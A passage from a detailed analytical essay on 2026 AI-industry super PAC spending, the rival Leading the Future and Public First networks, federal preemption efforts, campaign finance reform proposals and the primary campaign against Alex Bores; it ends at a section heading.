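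This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the network attacks anyone who works on AI regulation. But it is hard to reconcile with the network's other work. In November 2025 it started a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). And the final RAISE Act still regulates how companies develop models, which a16z thinks states shouldn't do. Perhaps the network accepts New York's law because it now resembles California's, which makes state rules less of a patchwork. In that case the network objects to strict or conflicting state laws, and Vlasto was right to call its position more complicated than opposition.

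### The argument for spending on elections

The donors' defense of the spending itself is more scattered. They argue partly that they are following the rules and that the network's main backers put their names in the launch statement. Leading the Future is more open about its donors than its rival Public First, whose nonprofit doesn't disclose them, although Anthropic announced its own gift.

The disclosure is incomplete, though. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

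Defenders also argue that start-ups need political influence of their own, as Horowitz did in 2023. The crypto industry's experience seems to support him, since Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital coins whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, after Fairshake's campaign. But AI investors already had lawmakers' attention before they had a super PAC. The House passed the ten-year moratorium they wanted months before Leading the Future existed.

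The claim that the other side organized first is half right. Opponents of the moratorium had enough support to defeat it in the Senate, and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been warning about AI for years. But Leading the Future moved first in election spending, and Brad Carson founded Public First to oppose it.

### Preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not overridden the states' AI laws. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how Republicans tried in November 2025, after the Senate defeated the moratorium, to add preemption to the must-pass annual defense bill. That attempt also failed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which begin with protecting children.

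Two later drafts would override state laws but offer concessions to the states' defenders. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan to override state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that went much further. It would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a bill would be a good test of the donors' stated aims, because it combines the single national standard they ask for with far stricter rules than a16z has proposed.

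Neither draft had produced agreement by mid-September, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, had told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party loses its majority in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though they think a federal standard could follow.

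Some Democrats might accept a national standard. Ted Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that both parties dislike "preempting with nothing", and noted that many Democrats had backed a children's safety bill with a federal floor for privacy. But a floor lets states add stricter rules, so it wouldn't give a16z the uniformity it wants. Even Carson says he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how strict the federal rules should be.

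### Whom the network endorsed

Leading the Future has supported politicians with very different views. They include Republicans such as Senator Lindsey Graham and the House candidate Chris Gober. In the spring of 2026 it endorsed Clarke and four other House Democrats, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The watchdog groups that wanted Liccardo to reject the endorsement wrote to all five, objecting that the money came from "Donald Trump's biggest backers" (Tech Oversight, 2026). In May the network also endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

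Clarke is the most surprising choice because she has proposed AI rules herself and, in December 2025, led 43 colleagues in opposing the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill. In their letter, they called a moratorium "wildly irresponsible given the lack of any federal legislation". Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat who signed it, also got the network's support. Think Big spent $289,695 on Clarke's primary, which she won, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

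These endorsements count against the simplest version of O'Farrell's accusation, that any legislator who works on AI regulation can expect to be attacked. They are also less contradictory than they seem, because Clarke could support a strong enough national standard. Her letter opposed preemption "unless and until Congress acts in a comprehensive manner".

But a group that wanted to discourage strict rules might also have good reason to help Clarke. She was likely to stay in Congress whatever the network did, and she will have more influence once Democrats control the House. Supporting her costs little and may get the network a hearing when they write a bill. A legislator who saw the network help Clarke and attack Bores could reasonably conclude that it tolerates legislators who call for regulation, or even vote against preemption, but will spend heavily against one who gets a strict law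 on AI developers passed.

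## The cases for countering the money and for changing the law

O'Farrell wants AI donors on both sides to voluntarily stop spending on elections. Others who share much of his alarm don't expect them to. Brad Carson and the other backers of Public First raise money to defend legislators who want to regulate AI, because they expect Leading the Future to keep attacking those legislators. Campaign finance reformers want the law to limit how much either network can collect.

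### Public First

Carson founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, according to Shaw's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). O'Farrell calls Public First Action, the organization at the center of the network, a PAC, but it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced its first gift. The error matters because the network's two super PACs have to name their donors and the nonprofit doesn't. O'Farrell's claim that Anthropic executives back the network is better supported. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The company itself has given forty times as much to the nonprofit.

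Public First Action had raised at least $50 million by April 2026 and more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About a quarter of the total arrived in the last ten days of June, which included the New York primary. The organizers attributed the surge to anger at super PAC attacks on candidates who favor regulation. The timing is consistent with their explanation, though they had an interest in giving it.

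The network wants the developers of the most powerful models to tell the public how they manage risks. It also wants export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It supports a federal framework but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards first. Like its rival, it works with both parties. One of its early choices was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee who had opposed a congressional attempt to bar states from passing AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026).

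The case for such a network is that it would make sponsoring an AI bill less risky for legislators. If Leading the Future dislikes a bill, the sponsor may face millions of dollars in attack ads, and few voters will have heard of the bill. A legislator without rich allies may reasonably drop it. If legislators expect a second network to answer the ads, each of them faces less risk, and Leading the Future has to spend more to make an example of any one of them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its first gift, saying that there were few organized efforts to mobilize politicians who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side.

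On this argument, Public First doesn't have to win every race, but legislators do have to believe that it will spend money to support them. Its heavy spending in support of Bores should help convince them. But it protects only legislators whose positions its donors favor. If a legislator's bill goes further than Public First likes, one AI network could attack the legislator while the other offers no support.

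### Anthropic's gifts and their condition

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026 and another $20 million on July 21. In February it argued that the policy decisions of the next few years would touch nearly every part of public life, that no federal framework was in sight, and that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that one of its own models had since found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that transparency rules alone were no longer enough. It said governments should also be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and ultimately slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act doesn't give New York the power to slow or block a release.

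The July announcement also says that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action may not spend them on electing or defeating candidates at any level of government. The February announcement mentions no such condition, and reporters took the first gift to be election money. Reuters wrote that Anthropic would spend it to back candidates, and Bloomberg Government headlined its story *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). But Anthropic hadn't promised in February to support any candidate, so the condition may well have applied from the start.

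The condition may achieve little, because a restricted gift can free up other money. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million of it on public education and $40 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the gift to pay for all its planned education and spend the full $60 million from other donors on elections. It has kept to the condition, but the gift has still raised its election spending by $20 million. Such a condition restrains a group only if the restricted gifts exceed what the group would have spent on the permitted purpose anyway.

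Public First's figures look similar to those in this example. If the $80 million it had raised by the end of June includes Anthropic's first gift, about $60 million came from other donors. The two rival networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, so other donors' money could easily have covered Public First's share. The condition therefore probably didn't reduce its spending on the primaries. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's gifts increased that spending, because that depends on how much Public First would otherwise have spent on education.

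Tax law makes the gifts even more useful. A 501(c)(4) must make social welfare its primary activity, and that doesn't include campaigning for candidates. Every extra dollar the nonprofit spends on education lets it spend more of other donors' money on campaigns without endangering its tax status.

The condition has some effect, because Public First has to put $40 million into education and policy work and so can't work only on elections. Anthropic can also truthfully say that its money didn't pay for any particular attack ad. But the condition makes the company's gift less visible, since a gift for policy work needn't appear in campaign filings. When Public Citizen added up corporate election money in June, Anthropic's pledge hadn't appeared in the federal data.

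### Objections to fighting money with money

One objection is that Public First runs on AI money too. In March, an opinion piece in The Nation (2026) warned that new lobbies were copying AIPAC's strategy of flooding races with cash. It named Anthropic rather than a16z in its opening line, and called the new spending "just as deceptive and destructive" as the pro-Israel lobby's. Demand Progress, which tracks AI election money, is less critical of Anthropic. It focuses its limited resources on Leading the Future because, as The American Prospect (2026) put it, Anthropic "appears to be at least somewhat less evil". That judgment is about what the donors want, so it wouldn't reassure O'Farrell, who objects to the method.

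Anthropic might also profit from the rules it supports. A company that already publishes safety reports loses little when the law requires them, and its competitors may lose more. Anthropic replies that regulation would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that the rules it favors would exempt smaller developers. That exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but the company could still gain an advantage over other large companies.

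Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. In 2024, Shaw reports, it lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have let the state act against developers before any harm occurred. It preferred to make companies liable for bad outcomes and leave them freer to decide how to prevent those outcomes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too strict and later signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic therefore resisted rules in 2024 that would have constrained it directly. In July 2026, however, it endorsed a government power to block releases, even though it is one of the few companies whose models a government might want to block. But endorsing a strict rule carries little risk until a bill containing it has a chance of passing, so the company's lobbying on such a bill would be better evidence of what it wants.

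The spending can also escalate, because each network can use the other's spending to ask its donors for more, as Public First did in June. By July the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them, CNBC reported. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described money flowing into contests from the Senate down to local offices. Many of those candidates had presumably never planned to campaign on AI.

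Carson's side can answer that if it held back unilaterally, Leading the Future would be unopposed. That is hard to dispute tactically, but it doesn't get O'Farrell what he wants. He asked for independent legislators, and one who survives an attack thanks to Public First has learned that it helps to have allies among AI donors.

### What the reformers found

The Campaign Legal Center treats the networks alike. Its case study of September 29, 2026 counts Anthropic as a donor alongside OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the founders of a16z. It puts their combined gifts to super PACs and dark money groups at over $180 million and describes the whole sum as an effort to elect friendly candidates. That description fits Anthropic's $40 million only if one disregards the condition attached to the money. Disregarding it is defensible because a nonprofit can easily move money around.

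The Center complains that a very small number of people with a financial stake in AI are dominating the debate over how to regulate it. It contrasts their priorities with the public's, citing a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It compares the donors to oil and drug companies, which have spent lavishly on elections and lobbying for decades.

Claypool (2026), in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, is more precise about what has changed since then. An oil or pipeline company that wants influence usually gives to a committee with ties to a party or a politician. Energy Transfer Partners, for example, gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. Crypto, AI and online betting companies have instead set up super PACs of their own, which enter both parties' primaries and put the industry's interests ahead of either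 party's. Claypool, who works for Public Citizen, calls these committees "corporate supremacist". His figures run through the first quarter of 2026:

| Super PAC | Industry behind it | Gifts to it from that industry's companies | The same companies' gifts to all super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | AI and Big Tech | $50 million | $60 million |
| Win for America | Online betting | $43 million | $46 million |
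| Fairshake | Cryptocurrency | $82 million | $189 million |

By this count, AI companies and their investors have followed crypto's example more closely than crypto companies now do. AI companies and investors gave five-sixths of their corporate money to their industry's own super PAC, while crypto companies gave less than half of theirs to their own and another $56 million to MAGA Inc. Nearly all of the AI money in the table came from one firm, a16z.

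Corporations of every kind had given $517 million by then, more than in the whole 2024 cycle and nearly three times as much as in the 2022 midterms. Public Citizen (2026) later raised the figure to $650 million. The AI industry's share is fairly small, but these totals include only gifts from companies, not the tens of millions that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave as individuals.

The comparison with oil is more accurate for lobbying than for super PACs. Oil and gas interests gave super PACs about $13.9 million in the 2024 cycle, according to Sludge, as cited by Gizmodo. Leading the Future got more than three times that from a16z alone.

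### What the reformers propose

Both groups want better disclosure. Claypool supports the DISCLOSE Act, a bill that would make groups that spend on elections, including both Public First Action and Build American AI, name their large donors. Disclosure also covers how groups spend the money. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the FEC about Leading the Future's alleged use of shell companies, which concerns whom the network's super PACs paid.

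Disclosure would make O'Farrell's prediction more likely to come true, since voters can't punish candidates for taking AI money they don't know about. But it wouldn't reduce the sums, and it might make a threat more effective, because a legislator who knows exactly how much money a hostile group has is likely to worry more.

The Campaign Legal Center also wants stronger rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates. These would matter most when a super PAC exists to elect one candidate and is run by that candidate's former aides. They would do much less about the conduct O'Farrell describes, because Leading the Future can frighten a legislator it has never spoken to, and Fairshake got friendly language from both Senate candidates in Nevada without spending anything on the race.

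Democracy 21's *Corruption in Washington Reaches Historic Levels* calls for a new system in which candidates for Congress can run competitive races without owing anything to large donors. The usual way to do this is public financing, in which the government funds candidates, often by matching small donations several times over. Public financing comes closest to meeting the need that Public First says it fills, because it would give a legislator under attack a way to respond without an AI company's money. The amounts would have to be large, since even a generous match might not keep up with a super PAC that can spend millions on one House primary.

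The most ambitious proposals would end unlimited political money. Claypool backs the Abolish Super PACs Act, which Representative Summer Lee and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced, and ultimately a constitutional amendment to overturn Citizens United. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so it is unlikely to pass soon, even with wide public support.

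Hawaii has tried to get around the ruling with a law under which corporations, as creations of the state, lack the power to spend on elections. Opponents are challenging it in court. Montana planned a November 2026 vote on a similar law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, favors this approach together with limits on super PACs. On its own, Hawaii's law would stop a16z from giving as a firm but leave its two founders free to give as individuals.

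### The free-speech objection and Maine's cap

Since Buckley v. Valeo in 1976, the Supreme Court has let governments limit political money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and it takes corruption to mean a favor in return for a favor. Charles Miller of the Institute for Free Speech argues that gifts to super PACs fall outside that definition. He told a federal appeals court in July 2026 that only money that ends up under a candidate's control raises a corruption problem, according to CommonWealth Beacon. He said a donor to an independent group gets "simply influence and access", which the Constitution protects "no matter how ugly people think that is".

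Reaching millions of voters is expensive, so a limit on how much money people may pool also limits how many voters they can reach. The legislators who would write the limits are the people the ads criticize. An investor who thinks Congress is about to wreck an industry has the same right to tell voters so as a scientist who thinks the industry is dangerous. A cap would apply equally to donors to Public First and Leading the Future. Miller's argument also shows how poorly O'Farrell's complaint fits the law. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear hasn't traded anything, so there may be no corruption under the Court's definition.

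Miller was arguing against a Maine law that nearly 75% of the state's voters approved in November 2024. The law bars anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on candidates. It covers only state and local races, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, so it wouldn't limit the AI networks' spending on congressional races. It could affect money aimed at state legislators, such as the $65 million that Claypool says Meta has put into super PACs for state races.

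The law's main purpose is to get a case to the Supreme Court. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor whose group Equal Citizens helped write it, first tried the idea in Massachusetts. The attorney general's office there kept it off the 2022 ballot, judging it probably unconstitutional. Maine doesn't screen ballot measures this way. Two conservative PACs sued soon after the Maine vote, and in July 2025 a federal judge blocked the law. The state and Equal Citizens appealed.

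Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, accepts Citizens United and argues that the SpeechNow court drew the wrong conclusion from it. The Supreme Court was considering spenders who are forbidden to coordinate with candidates, and who therefore can't strike a bargain with them if everyone obeys the law. But the law doesn't stop a donor to a super PAC from talking to a candidate. The donor could promise a senator to make a large gift to a friendly super PAC once a certain bill is dead. The super PAC could then spend the money without contacting the senator, so its spending would be independent even though the gift had bought a favor. An explicit deal like that would already be bribery, but bribery is hard to prove, which is one reason Congress caps gifts to candidates.

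The appeals judges in Boston took this seriously. Judge Seth Aframe suggested that a senator would naturally want a supportive super PAC to be well funded and "might do something" to make that happen. Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC "specifically set up for that one candidate" doesn't at least look corrupt, according to Davis (2026), in *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs*. But both examples involve a group that favors a particular politician. Leading the Future and Public First had between them spent on 40 candidates by the end of June, so a gift to either group is harder to call a favor to any one politician. A general cap would cover both groups, but they aren't the best illustration of why it is needed.

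Precedent favors the challengers. Every other federal appeals court to consider such a cap has rejected it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), whose members include Meta and Microsoft, filed a brief urging the Boston court to do the same. The Supreme Court moved further against limits on June 30, 2026, when it struck down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the decision left other contribution limits in place and that super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates. Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) predicts that parties will attract more money as a result, but that super PACs will stay popular.

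Justice Brett Kavanaugh remarked in the majority opinion that outside groups have "a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money". Miller told the Boston court that this meant "Game over." Lessig replied that the case was about spending, not contributions, and he is right that the justices weren't deciding Maine's question. But six of them joined a ruling that assumes a right to receive unlimited money, which suggests they will be hard to persuade otherwise.

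The Boston court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it upholds the cap, its decision will conflict with the other appeals courts' rulings, and the Supreme Court will almost certainly take the case. If it doesn't, Lessig will have to ask the justices to hear an appeal, and they turn down the vast majority of such requests.

A win for Lessig there would reach well beyond Maine, because Congress never repealed the $5,000 federal limit that the SpeechNow decision set aside. Under that limit, Leading the Future would have needed more than 7,500 people giving the maximum in both 2025 and 2026 to collect the $75.1 million it had reported by the end of March. Marc Andreessen could still spend $12.5 million on ads by himself, since the Court protects an individual's independent spending. But the ads would have to say that he paid for them, where they now name Think Big.

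## How much money was raised and spent

O'Farrell wrote that AI's most powerful players had raised "hundreds of millions of dollars", and that Leading the Future had raised "over $125 million". Other figures published for that network in 2026 range from about $50 million to more than $140 million. The figures vary so much mainly because people use "raised" both for money that donors have promised and for money that has arrived. Some people also treat money received as money spent, although a super PAC can leave half of it unspent.

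The table separates these quantities for the three main groups of AI committees.

| Network | Announced or pledged | Received by its super PACs | Spent on races | In the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $140 million (April 2026) | $75.8 million (early December 2026) | $37.6 million, federal (early December 2026) | $34 million (October 2026) |
| Public First | over $80 million (June 30, 2026) | $29.7 million (September 30, 2026) | $26.4 million, federal (December 1, 2026) | $1.8 million (September 30, 2026) |
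| Meta | $65 million or $110 million (February 2026) | probably $65 million (June 2026) | $1.9 million, mostly state (June 2026) | up to $63 million (June 2026) |

The main risk in adding up the filings is counting money twice when sister committees transfer it to each other. Tech Influence Watch puts Leading the Future's receipts at $80.8 million, but that seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the lead committee and again when that committee transferred it to Think Big. Without the transfer, the total is $75.8 million, the same as in Citation Needed's *Networks*, a July version of the tracker. Transformer's figures for Public First's three super PACs add up to $34.1 million, but one of the three had transferred $4.35 million to the other two.

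The spending column covers only independent expenditures, so it misses some advertising. NOTUS (2026) explained that a nonprofit can run an ad criticizing a named candidate's record on AI and report only its total income to the tax authorities once a year, as long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote against" or "defeat".

### Where the $125 million came from

Leading the Future's super PACs received $50.8 million in 2025, according to their FEC reports. When those reports came out at the end of January 2026, the group said it had raised $125 million. NOTUS reported that the larger figure included the group's nonprofits as well as its super PACs. The group also said it had $70 million in cash, while Bloomberg Government found $49.6 million in the super PACs' filings.

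Spending by the nonprofits probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the group had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it had either spent the other $55 million or not yet collected it. The super PACs had spent only about $1 million, so the nonprofits would have had to spend more than $50 million in a few months to account for the rest. That is over five times the budget of the advertising campaign the network announced that November.

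Unpaid pledges are a likelier explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged $50 million and the Brockmans another $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. Each pair had paid half by the end of 2025, leaving $50 million still to come. That and the $50.8 million received make about $101 million, and roughly $24 million in the nonprofits would bring the total to $125 million. If the nonprofits still had about $20 million of that $24 million, the $70 million in cash would make sense too. This is inference, because the nonprofits' accounts aren't public in enough detail to confirm it.

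Andreessen and Horowitz paid their second $25 million in February 2026. Tech Influence Watch doesn't list the Brockmans' second $25 million, though they could have given it to Build American AI without any public record. The super PACs have raised little since February. In October a Public First spokesperson said of Leading the Future, "Its biggest backers are walking away," according to Bot Mutiny. That fits the filings, but donors might also have stopped because the network still had $34 million it wasn't using.

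O'Farrell wrote that "the PAC" had raised over $125 million. If he meant the super PACs, that is wrong, because they had received about $76 million when his essay appeared. He was repeating an outdated figure from the network, which had increased its claimed total to more than $140 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The lead committee's cash fell from about $51 million at the end of March to $31.5 million at the end of June, a drop that appears to reflect transfers more than direct spending. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the committee had sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission.

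### Public First's unnamed donors and Meta's state committees

Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, gave about $24.3 million of the $29.7 million that its network's super PACs had received by the end of September, so the public can't tell who paid for about four-fifths of the money. Citation Needed's July tracker listed Public First as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. Spending could exceed fundraising by that much only if the tracker left out most of the nonprofit's money.

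If everyone kept to the condition on Anthropic's gifts, the super PACs' money must have come from other donors, most of whom remain unknown. When Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* described that gift as barred from influencing federal elections, so the condition predates the July announcement.

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future's super PAC. The other donors O'Farrell named were Perplexity, which gave $100,000, and Lonsdale's firm, which gave $250,000. The network claims to have raised over $140 million in total, so tens of millions of dollars either are held by nonprofits or never arrived, and outsiders can't tell which.

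Meta's total is uncertain because sources disagree. In February, Axios reported that the company had put $45 million into one committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and was putting $65 million into two new ones, for a total of $110 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, lists $45 million for the first committee and $20 million for one in California, a total of $65 million. Claypool also gives a total of $65 million, so Axios probably mistook Meta's total for an additional sum. The committees work mainly on state races, so totals for congressional races leave out most of their spending.

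### Andreessen Horowitz's $115.5 million

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that a16z had given $115.5 million in the midterm cycle. That total includes gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz as well as the firm, and it put them ahead of George Soros at $102.9 million and Elon Musk at $85 million, according to the Latin Times. They gave $50 million to Leading the Future and $47.5 million to Fairshake. Engadget, relaying the Times's analysis, also listed $12 million for MAGA Inc. and $900,000 for the Republican National Committee. That leaves about $5 million for other recipients.

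The same donors gave about $63 million in the 2024 cycle, so their giving rose by $52.5 million. The $50 million for AI accounts for nearly all of the increase.

But the size of the increase depends on when the midterm cycle begins. The Times seems to have included a16z's gift of over $23 million to crypto super PACs, made the day after the 2024 election. Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, counted only gifts since January 2025 and found $74 million from a16z and its founders to the major crypto and AI committees. Subtracting the $50 million for AI leaves $24 million for Fairshake, $23.5 million less than in the Times's count. The post-election gift would explain the difference almost exactly.

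The FEC's two-year cycle ends on December 31, so the gift counts toward the 2024 cycle under its calendar. The total from the firm and its founders would then have risen from about $86 million to about $92 million, a much smaller increase. The Times's method is better for judging what the donors wanted, since money given the day after an election can't influence it. But on the FEC's calendar, a16z would fall behind Soros, unless his total also includes gifts from late 2024.

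The firm's total seems to have changed little after May. In July, Citation Needed's *Companies* credited a16z with 47%, or about $94 million, of the $199 million it had counted from 18 AI-related companies. This is close to the Times's figure without the post-election gift.

### Companies and the people who run them

Sources also disagree about whether the $50 million given to Leading the Future came from a company or its founders. Tech Influence Watch lists it as four gifts of $12.5 million, two from each founder, and Transformer classes it as individual giving. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts $50 million to the super PAC as corporate money. These must be the same gifts, because the lead committee's $75.1 million consists of that $50 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000. Adding the founders'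 gifts to Public Citizen's corporate total would therefore count them twice.

The label matters more for OpenAI than for a16z, whose two founders run the firm. Citation Needed credits OpenAI with a quarter of the $199 million, or about $50 million. That matches the Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future plus $25 million that Greg Brockman gave MAGA Inc., according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The tracker seems to have credited the couple's gifts to Greg Brockman's employer. Duong similarly writes that OpenAI gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million.

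An executive's gift is weak evidence of what a company wants, and an ordinary employee's is weaker still. Transformer's list of donors to Public First, the network opposing the one Brockman funds, includes an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000, a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000, and several Anthropic employees who gave more. Anthropic and Meta gave large sums as companies, but individuals supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's super PAC money, so calling those donors "AI companies" is inaccurate unless one treats a16z's founders as the firm.

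### From $180 million given to $79 million spent

The Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in gifts from the AI industry by late September. Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). These figures can both be right because the first counts gifts and the second counts only spending on those seats.

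The Center may have reached its total by adding the $75.8 million given to Leading the Future's super PACs, Anthropic's $40 million and Meta's $65 million, for a sum of $180.8 million, though it could have used another combination, such as one that includes crypto gifts. Much of this money did not go to congressional races. Anthropic barred its $40 million from being spent on elections, and Meta's $65 million was mainly for state politics. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on congressional races and kept most of the rest, with the remainder going to running costs and other items, such as $3 million for a state committee in Florida.

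By that count, only $37.6 million of the $180.8 million paid directly for campaigning in House and Senate races. Public First's super PACs spent another $26.4 million, most of it from the unnamed donors, and smaller AI groups would have spent the remaining $15 million or so.

### Which of the essay's sums hold up

O'Farrell's claim that "hundreds of millions" were raised is defensible for AI alone, but only on a generous count. Leading the Future's claimed $140 million and Meta's $65 million add up to $205 million, but only about $141 million is known to have arrived. The day after the essay appeared, Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) gave a total of more than $237 million for 17 AI groups, including dark money groups. The claim is easily true if crypto is included, since Duong found that crypto and AI committees had together raised $274 million by the end of June.

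Later in the essay he writes of "hundreds of millions spent on campaign consultants and negative ads". That was wrong for AI spending alone. The Tech Oversight Project's 17 groups had spent about $54 million by then, and AI super PACs had spent only $79 million by the election. With crypto included, the total did reach hundreds of millions, but not until November, when White, in *Election results*, counted $112 million in general-election spending and $133.8 million in primaries for the same seats.

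It is also hard to tell how much of Leading the Future's spending went to consultants, because the Delaware companies it paid did work ranging from producing ads to consulting. American Mission paid one of these companies $17.4 million, and Think Big paid another $21.3 million. As of late October, the FEC had too few members to act on the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about these payments.

O'Farrell claimed that "a handful of billionaires" were spending nine figures. He was right that the donors were few, but Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million, short of nine figures. They had pledged $100 million, and their total exceeds that if it includes the a16z money for Fairshake.

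O'Farrell's figure for crypto spending on the 2024 elections is too low. He wrote that the industry spent "tens of millions", whereas Duong puts Fairshake's spending at $131 million across 71 congressional races.

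## The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th Congressional District covers the middle of Manhattan, roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026), so the Democratic primary winner can expect to win the seat. Jerry Nadler, who had been in Congress since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire, and many Democrats ran to succeed him. By spring, four stood out: State Assembly members Alex Bores, from the Upper East Side, and Micah Lasher, from the Upper West Side; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy with a large social media following; and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer who promised to impeach Trump. The primary was on June 23, 2026, twelve days after O'Farrell's essay.

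Leading the Future named Bores its first target on November 17, 2025. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They were referring to the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed. The network later accepted the amended version but kept opposing Bores, whose views it describes as extreme, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

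The race was probably the cheapest chance anyone would get to keep Bores out of Congress, because no candidate was an incumbent and the winner of such a safe seat may hold it for decades.

But Bores's main rivals were no friendlier to the network's views. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Schlossberg called it "watered down". Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* suggests this may be why the network endorsed nobody. Even if it defeated Bores, it had little hope of replacing him with someone who agreed with it.

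Bores's campaign said that the founders had publicly promised to "make an example" of him and had pledged $10 million to beat him, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who paid for ads supporting Bores, also blamed "threats to make examples of candidates". Both accounts come from Bores's side. The network said in its November announcement that it opposed him because of his legislation, which is compatible with wanting to make an example of him but doesn't prove it.

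Bores publicly welcomed the super PAC's opposition. The headline of *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025) summarized his response as "bring it on". He told WIRED that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation.

### The ads about Palantir

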